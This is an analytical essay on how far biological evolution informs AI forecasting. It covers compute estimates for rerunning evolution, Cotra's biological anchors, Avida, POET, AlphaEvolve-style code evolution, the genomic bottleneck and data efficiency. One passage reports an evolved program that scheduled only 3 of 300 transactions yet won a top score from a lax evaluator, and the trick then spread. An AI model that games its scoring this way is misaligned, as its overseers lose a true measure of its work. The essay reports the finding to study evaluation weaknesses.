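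AI developers never had this problem, in Pope's view. They put most of their computing power into training one large model, whereas in evolution billions of brains each learned from scratch and what they learned was then lost. AI therefore has no similar store of wasted learning to use. Pope still thinks fast progress is possible, because AI systems could speed up AI research or gather their own training data, for example by running biological experiments.

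Pope also concludes that forecasts of AI progress should not draw on evolution at all. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that understanding a historical case does not make it worthless as evidence, since by that standard forecasters would have to discard nearly every historical comparison. Pope gives a good reason not to expect AI to make the same jump from the same cause, but the objection is fair because humans are still an example of how removing one bottleneck can make possible abilities that were already close to developing.

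### Where language models stand

Pretraining gave language models the cultural knowledge that human ancestors took hundreds of thousands of years to build up. The largest cause of the jump in human abilities has therefore already had its effect on AI, so forecasters cannot use it as a reason to expect another jump. This supports Pope's position over Soares's. The cultural explanation also makes these models' breadth less mysterious, since people also get much of their range by learning what others know.

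Progress since 2023 only partly supports Christiano's expectation that it would be steady. The rapid rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores shows that AI systems can gain an individual ability very quickly. But no single advance has brought all the missing abilities at once, as a small change to a general core might have done. For example, the gains from GPT-4 to GPT-5 did not include long-term memory.

Something like the human jump is most likely to recur in long-term learning, because AI agents still lose most of what they work out in each session. This loss occurs when people use models, whereas Pope was writing about how developers train them. If a new method let models keep and share what they learned in millions of sessions, they could quickly acquire the practical knowledge that workers gain on the job and rarely write down.

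That case doesn't fit Christiano's account of evolution, because developers know how useful such learning would be and have been trying to provide it. It also doesn't show that one discovery would be enough. Most of human culture is already in the training data, so the gain would probably be much smaller than what humans gained from culture. It could still close one of the main remaining gaps in breadth.

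Culture contributes less to the abilities that chimpanzees and toddlers share, such as handling unfamiliar objects and finding their way around, neither of which requires reading. Children have these skills before they absorb most of their culture, whereas language models acquired the culture first. The human jump built on a body and brain that could already do these things, so it gives little reason to expect that a machine with a physicist's knowledge will soon handle objects as well as an ape does.

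## Estimates and simulations of evolution's search

Comparisons with other apes cover only the last six million years. Some researchers have instead estimated how much computation it would take to rerun the whole evolution of nervous systems until human-level intelligence appeared. The argument that engineers could evolve such intelligence in a computer depends on this estimate. Others have simulated evolution on a far smaller scale to see what it produces.

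### Counting neurons

Shulman and Bostrom assume that testing the candidates would take the most computation. Measuring a simulated animal's intelligence requires simulating its brain as it develops, learns and acts, so they count neurons rather than animals. The world has about 10¹⁹ insects. If each had as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 10⁵, insects would have 10²⁴ in total. Allowing another factor of ten for all other animals brings the total to 10²⁵. People hardly affect the count, because before farming there were fewer than ten million, with under 10¹⁸ neurons between them.

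The usual unit of computation is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is a single piece of arithmetic such as one multiplication. FLOPS is the number of these per second. The cost of simulating a neuron depends on how much detail the simulation includes. To fit a billion years of evolution into a one-year run, the computer must also work a billion times faster than life did:

| Model of the neuron | FLOPS per neuron | FLOPS to rerun evolution in a year |
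|---|---|---|
| Abstract model of groups of neurons | 1–10 | 10³⁴–10³⁵ |
| Very simple single neuron | 1,000 | 10³⁷ |
| Realistic electrical behaviour | 1.2 million | 10⁴⁰ |
| Realistic behaviour in each part of the cell | 1.2–12 billion | 10⁴³–10⁴⁴ |

The last column is the FLOPS needed to simulate one neuron, multiplied by 10²⁵ neurons and by 10⁹. Shulman and Bostrom give a range of 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOPS. The top of their range agrees with their inputs, but the bottom should be about 10³⁴. At 10³¹, each neuron would have to be simulated with one operation every 1,000 seconds.

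Correcting the figure strengthens their conclusion that a century of steady progress in computing would not be enough. The fastest supercomputer when they wrote ran at 10¹⁶ FLOPS, and ordinary computers were taking about 6.7 years to become ten times faster. A century at that pace would bring 15 tenfold improvements, which is almost exactly enough to reach the 10³¹ FLOPS they printed but leaves computers about 1,000 times too slow for the corrected 10³⁴.

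These figures are computing speeds, which over a one-year run add up to between about 3 × 10⁴¹ and 4 × 10⁵¹ FLOP. This total excludes simulating the animals' bodies and surroundings, which would take more computation. But it assumes present-day numbers of insects for a billion years, which is longer than nervous systems have existed.

### What an engineer could save

Natural selection was not trying to produce intelligence, so an engineer who was could avoid much of the work. Shulman and Bostrom suggest several ways:

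- **Start later.** Computers run on electricity, so nobody needs to evolve the chemistry that powers a cell.
- **Select only for intelligence.** Much of natural selection acts on other things, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites.
- **Remove the penalties.** A simulated animal need not bear the costs of a large brain or risk dying young.
- **Learn from failures.** Evolution keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal, and it cannot use the fact that similar mutations tend to have similar effects.
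- **Guide the search.** An engineer can notice when a population is stuck, and can set tests that get harder gradually.
- **Test cheaply.** A short test in a simple artificial world may reveal as much as a whole life in a realistic one.

They say that the savings could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, meaning factors of ten, and that they have no good basis for choosing between these. The choice makes an enormous difference to the total:

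| Savings | Lowest estimate (FLOP) | Highest estimate (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 × 10⁴¹ | 4 × 10⁵¹ |
| 5 orders of magnitude | 3 × 10³⁶ | 4 × 10⁴⁶ |
| 10 orders of magnitude | 3 × 10³¹ | 4 × 10⁴¹ |
| 25 orders of magnitude | 3 × 10¹⁶ | 4 × 10²⁶ |

A single modern graphics chip could perform 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP in less than an hour, while no foreseeable computer could perform 4 × 10⁵¹ FLOP. To measure a shortcut's value, someone would have to evolve intelligence with it and without it, and nobody has done either. The savings from different shortcuts may also overlap. For example, selecting only for intelligence already removes some of the penalties for having a large brain, so an engineer cannot simply multiply the savings from those two shortcuts.

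### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, used estimates of this kind to forecast "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. This definition is based on impact, but a system with human cognitive breadth would probably meet it. According to Epoch AI's summary of her draft report, Cotra asked how much computation it would take to train such a system with 2020 methods, and based her answers, called "anchors", on biology.

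The evolution anchor is the computation performed by all nervous systems since the first neurons. Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ creatures were alive at any time and that the average one computed as much as a nematode, a tiny worm. The median estimate was about 10⁴¹ FLOP, close to the corrected low end of Shulman and Bostrom's range. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a February 2026 retrospective, gives 10⁴⁵. Both figures are far too large to be feasible.

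The lifetime anchor is the computation one human brain performs between birth and the age of 32. Cotra set its median at about 10²⁸ FLOP because human inventions are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts, and because a lower figure would have implied that systems from around 2020 already had a good chance of being transformative.

The genome anchor assumes that the AI system needs as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, and about as much processing per second as a brain. Training would be more efficient than natural selection, because it would calculate how to improve each parameter instead of trying random changes. But natural selection tests a genome over an animal's life, so the anchor assumes that each piece of feedback takes years of experience. Its median estimate of the compute needed for training is about 10³³ FLOP.

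Three further anchors assume a neural network with the brain's processing speed and the number of parameters typical of networks that fast. They differ in how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the network helped. The experience needed might be seconds for predicting a word and months for running a business.

| Anchor | Median FLOP | Weight in the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
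| Neural network, feedback within about 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, feedback within about 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, feedback within about 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| All of these are too low | – | 10% |

### From computation to a date

To turn the anchors into a forecast, Cotra estimated how much computation a developer could afford each year. Three trends determined this:

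1. Better methods would halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years.
2. The price of computation would halve about every two and a half years, levelling off once it had fallen by a factor of a million.
3. From 2025, spending on the largest training run would double every two years, up to 1% of the largest economy's annual output.

The probability of transformative AI by a given year is then the probability that a developer could afford the required computation by that year. The calculation gave about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Cotra rounded the median year to 2050.

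The evolution anchor had little effect on that date. Astral Codex Ten notes that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, and that keeping only the anchor based on a brain-sized network with feedback over hours to days would hardly change the result. The evolution anchor mainly adds a small chance of a very late arrival.

### The anchors and today's training runs

In mid-2026 Epoch AI listed xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, as the model with the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Training computation for leading language models had been growing about fivefold a year. If that continued, the largest runs at the end of 2026 would use around 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That is half the lifetime anchor, but about 200,000 times less than the genome anchor and 20 trillion times less than the evolution anchor.

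This comparison understates AI's progress because the anchors assume 2020 methods. If better methods have tripled training efficiency every year, as a later review of the forecast estimated, Grok 4's training was equivalent to about 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 methods. By this measure, AI passed the median of the lifetime anchor in 2025 without becoming transformative in Cotra's sense, which supports the low weight Cotra gave that anchor. A run at the end of 2026 would be equivalent to about 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP, still only about a twentieth of the lowest neural network anchor.

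Today's AI systems already have considerable breadth, and building them took many orders of magnitude less computation than the evolution anchor. The anchor could still be accurate about what evolution needed, because language models start from text written by people. But it now looks far too high as an estimate of what engineers need for most of the human range.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky (2021) argues in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* that the amount of computation a brain uses is no guide to the amount an AI system will use, and draws an analogy with energy. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because brains and AI programs use energy in such different ways. The essay begins with an imagined 1988 conversation with Hans Moravec, who was then projecting human-level AI for about 2010 by comparing computers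 with brains.

Yudkowsky also expected researchers to find new methods that would make the calculation irrelevant. Similarly, aeroplanes went from impossible to build in 1900 to possible in 1920, mainly for reasons other than cheaper engines.

One answer is that the anchors set a rough upper limit. Training one enormous model is a brute-force approach, so if researchers find a cleverer one, AI will arrive sooner. This is a reasonable defence of the method but a poor defence of the 2050 median, because if better methods would probably bring AI before 2050, that date is too late to be the best guess.

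The analogy with watts is unfair in one respect, because computation is clearly a relevant resource for AI. Larger training runs have improved models in a regular way for years. But that regularity comes from comparing AI models with each other, so it does not show how to convert a brain's computation, let alone a nematode's, into an amount of training. Yudkowsky was mainly criticizing this conversion.

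According to Astral Codex Ten, no new method has overturned the forecast's framework, and progress has mostly come from more computation and steadily better use of it, as Cotra assumed. But it adds that Yudkowsky now looks right to have expected AI well before 2050, on the grounds that either current methods would succeed quickly or researchers would find new ones.

### Why the forecast was too late

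Cotra moved the median to 2040 in 2022. In 2023 Tom Davidson published a version of the model in which AI speeds up AI research. This change brought the version's median forward from 2053 to 2043.

In 2025 John Crox compared the assumptions in both models with data from Epoch AI. Cotra and Davidson had predicted spending and hardware prices fairly well, but they had greatly underestimated how quickly better methods would improve efficiency. Crox found that efficiency was improving threefold a year, while the models had assumed about 30%. Overall, the computation available for training, adjusted for efficiency, was growing 10.7-fold a year, compared with the 3.6-fold the models had assumed.

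Errors in a growth rate compound over time. The most plausible anchors were about 12 orders of magnitude above the computation used for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. Growth of 3.6-fold a year would close that gap in about 22 years, while growth of 10.7-fold a year would close it in less than 12. With the corrected figures, Davidson's model predicts AGI in 2030.

Cotra had based the estimate largely on a study of image classifiers. The study found that by 2019 the best classifiers could match AlexNet, a 2012 program, with 44 times less computation. By then AlexNet's level was an easy target, and later research found that methods improve much faster on tasks at the limit of what AI can do. Cotra had warned that the estimate was the least researched part of the model.

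The error was in the part of the model about technology, so correcting it neither supports nor undermines the biological anchors. A model with the wrong anchors could also predict 2030. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, March 2026), Cotra, who now works at METR, says that forecasts about software engineering made in January already felt much too conservative. Those forecasts used METR's time horizons and no biology.

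### Evolving a complex function in Avida

Evolving intelligence in a computer depends on whether mutation and selection can build complicated abilities there. Lenski, Ofria and colleagues tested this in *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003) using Avida, a program in which small pieces of software copy themselves and compete for computing time.

Each population began with 3,600 identical 50-instruction programs that could only copy themselves. Copying sometimes introduced errors, such as swapping one instruction for another. A program that performed one of nine logic functions on the numbers it received got extra computing time, so it copied itself faster. The hardest function, EQU, compares two strings of ones and zeros and marks every position where they match. Performing EQU multiplied a program's speed by 32, while performing one of the easiest functions doubled it.

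The researchers varied which of the other eight functions earned a reward:

| Functions rewarded | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| All except one or two simpler functions | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

The populations rewarded only for EQU produced 21 million different programs on average, compared with 12 million when all nine functions earned rewards, because their programs were smaller and reproduced faster. But EQU takes many instructions working together, and without rewards for simpler functions, selection did not preserve the parts. In the population the researchers studied most closely, the first program to perform EQU needed 35 of its 60 instructions to do so, and 22 of those also served simpler functions.

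No particular simpler function was essential for evolving EQU, and fitness sometimes fell along the way. In the same population, the mutation just before EQU appeared had disabled a simpler function and cut the program's fitness by more than half. When the researchers reversed that mutation, EQU disappeared too. A search that rejected every harmful mutation would have missed this route.

Lenski and colleagues anticipate the complaint that they "stacked the deck" by rewarding steps that led to EQU. They reply that, according to evolutionary theory, complex features arise in exactly this way. This is a good answer for biology but less reassuring for an engineer. Shulman and Bostrom list rewarding intermediate steps among the ways engineers could search with less computation than evolution used. In Avida, nearly half the populations evolved EQU with these rewards, and none did without them.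 But the researchers could provide the rewards because they knew how logic functions build on one another, and nobody has a similar list of steps that lead to human-level intelligence.

### Open-ended evolution and where it stalls

Once Avida's populations had all nine functions, they also had nothing to gain from new ones. Researchers who study open-ended evolution try to avoid such endpoints by having the program invent new challenges as it runs.

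The best-known example is POET, which researchers at Uber AI Labs introduced in 2019. It evolves obstacle courses together with simulated two-legged walkers that try to cross them. The program makes new courses by altering old ones and keeps those that are neither too easy nor too hard for the current walkers. It also tries walkers from one course on the others, and what a walker learned on one course sometimes helps it on another. POET produced walkers that crossed very difficult courses on which direct training from scratch failed.

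The original POET eventually ran out of new challenges because it could vary only a few features, such as the width of gaps and the height of stumps. In 2020 the researchers gave it a more flexible way to generate terrain, and it kept producing new, solvable courses for much longer. But every challenge was still a strip of ground to be walked across. However long it ran, POET could not produce a creature that used tools or language, because its world contained neither.

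In simulations of evolution, people usually choose the kind of world, the kind of body and the measure of success, and the search cannot go beyond those choices. Nobody makes these choices in nature, where organisms are part of one another's environment and every new species creates new problems and opportunities for the rest. No one yet knows how to reproduce that in a computer without simulating an entire biosphere, and an estimate that counts only neurons leaves it out.

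### AlphaEvolve

Recent systems replace random mutation with a language model. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) introduced the best-known of them, which works in a loop:

1. A person supplies a starting program and an evaluator, which is another program that runs each candidate and scores it.
2. The system picks some of the better programs found so far and shows them to a language model.
3. The model writes a changed version that it predicts will do better.
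4. The evaluator scores the new program, the system stores it, and the loop repeats.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that the model makes sensible edits based on the logic of earlier programs and any advice from the user, rather than "random character flips". A random change usually breaks a program, so this method wastes far fewer attempts than blind mutation.

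AlphaEvolve improved the best known result on about a fifth of the more than 50 open mathematics problems it was tried on. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports that for multiplying matrices (grids of numbers), it matched the best known method on 38 of 54 sizes and beat it on 14. It multiplied two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers in 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969. According to *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026), it also helped lower the upper bound on the exponent that describes how fast the work must grow for very large matrices, to 2.371177.

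It has also been useful outside mathematics. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that one of its circuit designs is in the company's next generation of AI chips, and that it cut errors in detecting genetic variants by 30%. In each of these problems, a program can score the answer.

### How much of the work does evolution do?

AlphaEvolve has inspired many similar systems, and researchers have begun to check whether the evolutionary part helps. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared one of them, ShinkaEvolve, with two much simpler methods on nine mathematical problems, with a budget of $20 per problem for each method. Asking a language model for many independent programs and keeping the best one did at least as well as ShinkaEvolve on four problems. Asking in rounds, with a random selection of earlier working programs in the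 prompt, did at least as well on six.

The way a person set up the problem mattered more than the search method. On one problem, every method scored 0.3521, where lower is better. When the researchers rewrote the problem to allow a wider class of solutions, every method reached 0.3482. Gideoni and colleagues call such systems a "confined" form of open-ended search because the systems cannot change the part of the problem that matters most. POET was limited in the same way by its few kinds of obstacle.

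Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, point out that earlier comparisons had favoured evolution. An evolutionary step uses about six times as many tokens as an independent attempt, because its prompt includes earlier programs. Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and they determine its cost. When both methods had the same token budget, evolution won by 5% or less in 12 of 15 comparisons. In the other three, all on the Heilbronn problem, it won by 23–28%. That problem is to place points so that the smallest triangle between any three of them is as large as possible, and improving a good solution kept producing better results.

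These margins may understate the benefit of evolution, because its scores were still rising when the comparison stopped, while the scores of independent attempts had mostly levelled off. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) also found in *Evolution or Illusion?* that the ranking of evolutionary methods changes with the budget, so a single comparison is not decisive.

Records of individual runs show much wasted effort. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examined 121 runs of four systems. About 30% of the lines of code the models added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier. A typical run made a few large improvements and then levelled off, and in the mathematical problems the winning program was usually only about six steps from the starting one. The models most often adjusted a number, though changes to a program's overall structure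 were more likely to raise its score.

An engineer might save computation by using a short, simple test, but such a test is also easier to pass without the ability it is supposed to measure. In one task, the program had to schedule 300 database transactions, and Oved and colleagues found that the highest-scoring program scheduled only three. The scoring program accepted this and gave it five times the baseline score. Selection then spread the trick, and in the worst run the top 69 programs all used it.

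In the newer *AgentDiscover* (Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent directs the search itself. It decides which earlier attempts to look at, runs its own experiments and chooses when to change direction. A database stores every attempt, so a fresh copy of the agent can take over when the first one gets stuck. On 11 mathematical and engineering tasks, the system equalled or beat every other system that used the same language model. The agent can still use evolutionary rules to choose which programs to improve, but doesn't have to. As models get better, the hand-built imitation of natural selection seems to be the part of these systems that matters least.

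### Has simulated evolution produced breadth from scratch?

No simulated evolution has produced anything close to human cognitive breadth from scratch. Avida evolved logic functions, and POET evolved ways of walking. In 2020, Google's AutoML-Zero came closer to evolving something general. It started with empty programs and basic mathematical operations, and evolved programs that learn, including a small neural network and a standard method for training it. But people had chosen the image-classification tasks and divided each program into a part that learns and a part that predicts, and the evolved programs could only classify simple images.

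AlphaEvolve and its successors handle many more subjects, but their language models had learned programming and mathematics from human writing before the search began. Most of the systems' breadth comes from that training, although the search can find a better program than any person has written.

The failure to evolve breadth from scratch is weak evidence that breadth is hard to evolve, because the experiments were so small. The 460 Avida populations in the three sets of trials executed about 5 × 10¹² instructions in total. If one instruction counts as one FLOP, that is about 10²⁹ times less than the lowest estimate of the compute needed to rerun evolution without any savings.

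How these experiments stalled is more informative. Avida's programs had no further functions to gain, and the original POET ran out of new kinds of course. More computing power would not have helped either much. So 10⁴¹ FLOP might still not be enough to evolve intelligence without a simulated world in which a wide range of abilities stayed useful. To learn how much computation evolving intelligence would take, researchers would first need a system that keeps gaining new kinds of ability as they give it more computing power. They could then measure how fast it gains them and estimate how far it still is from intelligence.

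## How AI training differs from evolution

Engineers produced today's broad AI systems by training neural networks, so the history of life is a guide to AI only as far as training resembles evolution. People who disagree about how close the resemblance is are usually relying on different analogies.

### When an analogy is evidence

An analogical argument uses known similarities between two things to support the conclusion that they share something else, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013). *Analogical reasoning as an inference scheme* points out that two things can have many properties in common without giving us any reason to expect a particular further one.

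In the 1960s the philosopher Mary Hesse argued that an analogy supports a conclusion only if the shared features plausibly cause the result. She called the known similarities between two things the positive analogy, the known differences the negative analogy, and the features nobody has checked yet the neutral analogy.

An inventor in 1899 might have compared a glider with a soaring bird. Both have wings that produce lift by pushing air downwards, and this similarity is part of the positive analogy. The glider has no feathers and does not flap, but these differences barely weaken the analogy, because a fixed wing also produces lift as long as something keeps it moving forward. The inventor would not yet have known whether a glider could balance by twisting its wings, as birds do, so this possible similarity belonged to the neutral analogy until the Wright brothers tried it. It worked because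 twisting a wing changes its lift, whatever the wing is made of.

Training and natural selection both improve a system through a long series of small changes, without anyone understanding the result. The changes are random in evolution but calculated in training. To predict whether training will produce human-level cognitive breadth, we need to know which features of human evolution and learning caused that breadth, and whether training shares them.

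### Four ways to match training with biology

| Mapping | Counterpart of the genome | Counterpart of lifetime learning | What it predicts about breadth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training is like evolution | The trained parameters | What the model learns while people use it | A trained model can go on to learn new subjects by itself |
| Training is like lifetime learning | The program that engineers write | Training | A system has to keep training in order to learn as people do |
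| Training does the work of both | The network's starting structure | Part of training | Models need far more data than children, and a better starting structure would reduce the need |
| Research is like evolution | The designs that engineers keep | Training | Breadth grows as fast as people find better designs |

Some of these mappings are compatible. Someone who compares training with lifetime learning can also think that engineers do the job evolution did for animals. The choice of mapping also affects forecasts of a sudden jump in generality. Pope argues that these forecasts depend on causes specific to evolution.

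### Byrnes's case against training as evolution

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2021), in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, rejects a version of the evolution mapping that has three parts:

- An automated search, such as training, finds a second algorithm, the trained model.
- The search does the real design work, so the programmers do not know how the model learns.
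- The trained model is an AGI by itself, with the search switched off.

Byrnes expected AGI to fit at most two of these. He prefers to compare the genome with the engineers' code, childhood with training, and an adult with the trained model.

One of his reasons is that automated search suits programs that are complicated but quick to run. A program that recognises trucks needs a lot of detail about trucks, and a computer can run it thousands of times a second. Learning algorithms, by contrast, follow a few simple principles but can take weeks to run on a supercomputer, so a search could test very few of them. People had designed all the well-known ones.

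Byrnes also doubted that training would produce a model that starts with wide knowledge and can add to it without limit. A model that already knows what is in a biology textbook can pass a quiz on it without reading the book, so training does less to make the model good at learning. Developers would also have to solve open-ended learning twice, once in the training program and again inside the model. This conflict didn't arise in evolution because the genome carries almost no knowledge of the world, so the brain has to learn. Byrnes said this was probably the weakest part of his case.

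His remaining objection is that networks are slow at tasks nobody planned for. To sort a list, for example, a network would have to multiply matrices, which is far slower than running an ordinary sorting program.

Later results have weakened all three arguments. In 2025 a Google DeepMind team published a reinforcement learning rule that beat human-designed ones on a standard set of Atari games. An automated search discovered the rule, although people designed the framework for the search. Models can now also write and run ordinary programs when a task requires them, as GPT-6 Astra did when it wrote a maze solver for ARC-AGI-3. Astra learned that benchmark's unfamiliar games with its parameters fixed, so training had given it both knowledge and a way of learning.

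Astra has not shown learning that accumulates for months. Byrnes's example of a system without continued learning was an amnesiac, and Hendrycks and colleagues described GPT-5 the same way. The evolution mapping has therefore predicted learning within a session fairly well, while Byrnes's mapping better explains why models are poor at learning a job.

### The genomic bottleneck

Evolution cannot have stored a person's knowledge in the genome, because the genome is too small. It has about three billion letters of four kinds. Each letter carries two bits, which makes six billion bits, or three-quarters of a gigabyte. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, compares this with what it would take to list every connection in a human brain:

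1. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with at least 10³ connections each, or 10¹⁴ connections.
2. Picking out one neuron among 10¹¹ takes log₂(10¹¹), or about 37 bits.
3. The whole list therefore takes 37 × 10¹⁴, or 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits.
4. Dividing by the genome's 6 × 10⁹ bits gives a shortfall of about 600,000 times.

Zador rounds the shortfall up to a factor of a million. The worm *C. elegans* has no such shortfall. Its genome holds about 200 million bits, while a table of every possible connection among its 302 neurons has only about 90,000 entries.

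The genome of an animal with a large brain must therefore encode rules for wiring, a constraint Zador calls the genomic bottleneck. These rules can be very short. For example, "Connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" specifies a grid of any size. An arbitrary wiring diagram would need 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, but a real brain has many repeated patterns and may hold much less information.

Short rules can still produce elaborate behaviour. A colt walks within hours of birth. Deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species dig the same kind of burrow as their biological parents. Zador argues that most animal behaviour is innate, and that where animals do learn, inborn wiring makes learning fast. Rat pups, for example, have an innate ability to form mental maps, and they learn the contents of a map the first time they explore outside the nest.

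Training has no comparable bottleneck. Meta's Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, nearly 190 times as much as a human genome. Pretraining can write facts directly into those parameters. If the bottleneck is part of what made animals good at learning, this difference is a major part of the negative analogy.

### Experiments with compressed networks

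In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024), Shuvaev, Lachi, Zador and colleagues built an artificial version of the bottleneck. A large network did a task, and a much smaller one served as its genome. The small network took the labels of any two neurons in the large network and produced the strength of the connection between them.

The researchers trained the large network briefly, trained the small one to reproduce its connections, and rebuilt the large one from the result. They repeated this many times, then tested the rebuilt network before training it further.

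| Task | Compression | Random network | Rebuilt network | Fully trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 10% | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 10% | 79% | 98% |
| Small colour photographs | 92-fold | 10% | 76% | 89% |

Even after roughly 3,500-fold compression, a network played the video game BeamRider almost perfectly from the start, so a small set of rules can evidently encode a skill.

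The results are more mixed on whether a bottleneck helps a network learn other things. On the photographs, rebuilt networks started ahead but then improved no faster than ordinary ones. Compression on handwritten digits slightly slowed learning on pictures of clothing. Compression on photographs helped with house numbers, cutting the training needed from about 20 passes through the data to one, but copying the original network's connections without compressing them also helped. Compression had an advantage when the researchers transferred only the network's earliest layers, which detect simple visual features.

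The most suggestive result came from networks trained to control a simulated cheetah, with rewards for moving forward. Ordinary networks often learned to make the cheetah tumble or slide on its back. Networks rebuilt after 4.9-fold compression made it run normally, and they adapted faster when the researchers raised gravity by half. The compression seems to have removed tricks that worked in only one setting.

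This falls short of showing that a bottleneck produces breadth. Each network did one simple task, and the compression was far less than 600,000-fold. What the large network learned was also encoded directly in its "genome", whereas what animals learn is not encoded in their genes.

### Fitting the data directly

In 2020, the neuroscientist Uri Hasson and colleagues argued instead that brains and artificial networks work in much the same way, by adjusting a huge number of connections until they fit a dense sample of experience. Neither has to discover simple underlying rules. If someone has seen a face from many angles, a new angle almost always falls between two familiar ones. Hasson and colleagues regard natural selection as another blind fitting process. On their view, a model's breadth should extend about as far as its data does, and filling a gap requires more varied data.

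*Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* supports this account for vision. The researchers raised chicks in bare chambers with a single object, then recreated the chambers in a video game engine and trained networks on what a chick moving around inside would see. Like the chicks, the networks learned to recognise the object from new angles. Networks that learned from the order in which views appeared also tended to succeed and fail at the same angles as the chicks.

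So networks do not always need more data than animals. But recognising an object is only one skill. A newly hatched chick can also walk and peck, which it did not learn by watching, so Hasson's account fits its eyesight better than the rest of its behaviour.

### How much data children and models receive

A child hears up to about 100 million words by the age of 13. In *Andrej Karpathy*, an October 2025 interview, Patel says Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens. At three-quarters of a word per token, that is about 11 trillion words, more than 100,000 times as many as the child hears.

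If visual input is counted, the comparison reverses, and a young child receives more data than a large language model. LeCun often points out in talks how much children see. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the two optic nerves have about two million fibres between them. If each fibre carries one byte a second, the child has received about 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes. Llama 3's training text, at four bytes a token, comes to 6 × 10¹³ bytes, about half as much.

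Neither ratio measures how well a learner uses its data. Most of what a child sees is nearly identical to what the child saw a moment earlier. Children who are blind from birth still learn to talk and can grow up to practise law, so human breadth can't depend on the volume of images. Llama 3, meanwhile, learned to discuss far more subjects than any 13-year-old, so it needed some of the extra text just to cover them.

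The kind of data also differs. Zador mentions a system that learned to answer questions about pictures from more than ten million labelled examples. To get that many, a child would have to ask a question every three seconds, day and night, for a year.

Evolution does not close the gap, because a child's brain reflects its ancestors' experience only through the genome. The genome could have supplied a good way of learning and some useful expectations about the world, but not 11 trillion words of knowledge.

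### Learning from less

Since 2023 the BabyLM Challenge has tested how much language models can learn from about as much language as a child encounters, by inviting teams to train them on no more than 100 million words. On the first round's tests, which mostly covered grammar and basic language understanding, the winning design outscored models trained on trillions of words. In 2024 the organisers let teams add images, but no entry that used them beat the organisers' baseline models.

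In 2024, a New York University team trained a fairly ordinary network on 61 hours of video from a camera worn by one young child. The network learned to match words to objects and picked the right picture out of four 62% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

These experiments weaken the idea that a network needs an inborn grammar, or an internet's worth of text, to learn the basics of a language. They don't show that training on as much language as a child hears is enough to produce the child's range of abilities. A model that has learned grammar from 100 million words still can't reason or plan as well as a 13-year-old who has heard the same number.

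Developers can also use more computation to reduce the data they need. In 2025, Stanford researchers assumed a fixed supply of text and unlimited computing power. They matched the results of their usual method with about a fifth of the data by combining several large models and limiting how much each memorised its text. That fivefold reduction is useful but small compared with a 100,000-fold gap.

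### Sutton's case for learning from experience

Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, told Patel in a September 2025 interview (*Richard Sutton*) that language models are the wrong starting point. In his view, they learn what a person would say in a given situation, not what will happen next, and they do not adjust when something unexpected happens. By contrast, an animal learns throughout its life by acting, seeing the consequences, and changing its behaviour to get more reward.

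Sutton argues that the world is too big for prior training to cover everything an agent needs. For example, a new employee becomes useful by learning about particular clients and colleagues. He also says that animals, unlike models, never learn from examples of the correct action. He thinks understanding a squirrel would take us almost all the way to understanding human intelligence.

Patel objected that people need imitation to learn skills too complicated for anyone to work out alone, such as hunting seals in the Arctic. Sutton agreed, but called imitation a small addition to trial and error. His view is hard to accept as an account of human breadth, because squirrels also learn by trial and error, and the comparison with other apes suggests that learning from others gave people much of their breadth.

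Sutton also pointed out that a digital system could learn something once and pass it on by copying, which is an advantage over humans because every child has to learn about the world from the beginning.

### Karpathy's ghosts

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, replied a few days later in *Animals vs Ghosts* (Karpathy, 2025). He argues that animals, unlike Sutton's ideal learner, don't start from nothing. A newborn zebra can run after its mother within a few dozen minutes. It couldn't do this if it had to begin by twitching its muscles at random, as an untrained reinforcement learning system does. Evolution gave it a good starting point. Engineers can't rerun evolution, but they can pretrain models on internet text, which Karpathy calls "our crappy evolution". He compares the result to a ghost rather than an animal because it imperfectly imitates the people who wrote the text.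 He thinks these ghosts may become more like animals, or may stay as different from them as planes are from birds.

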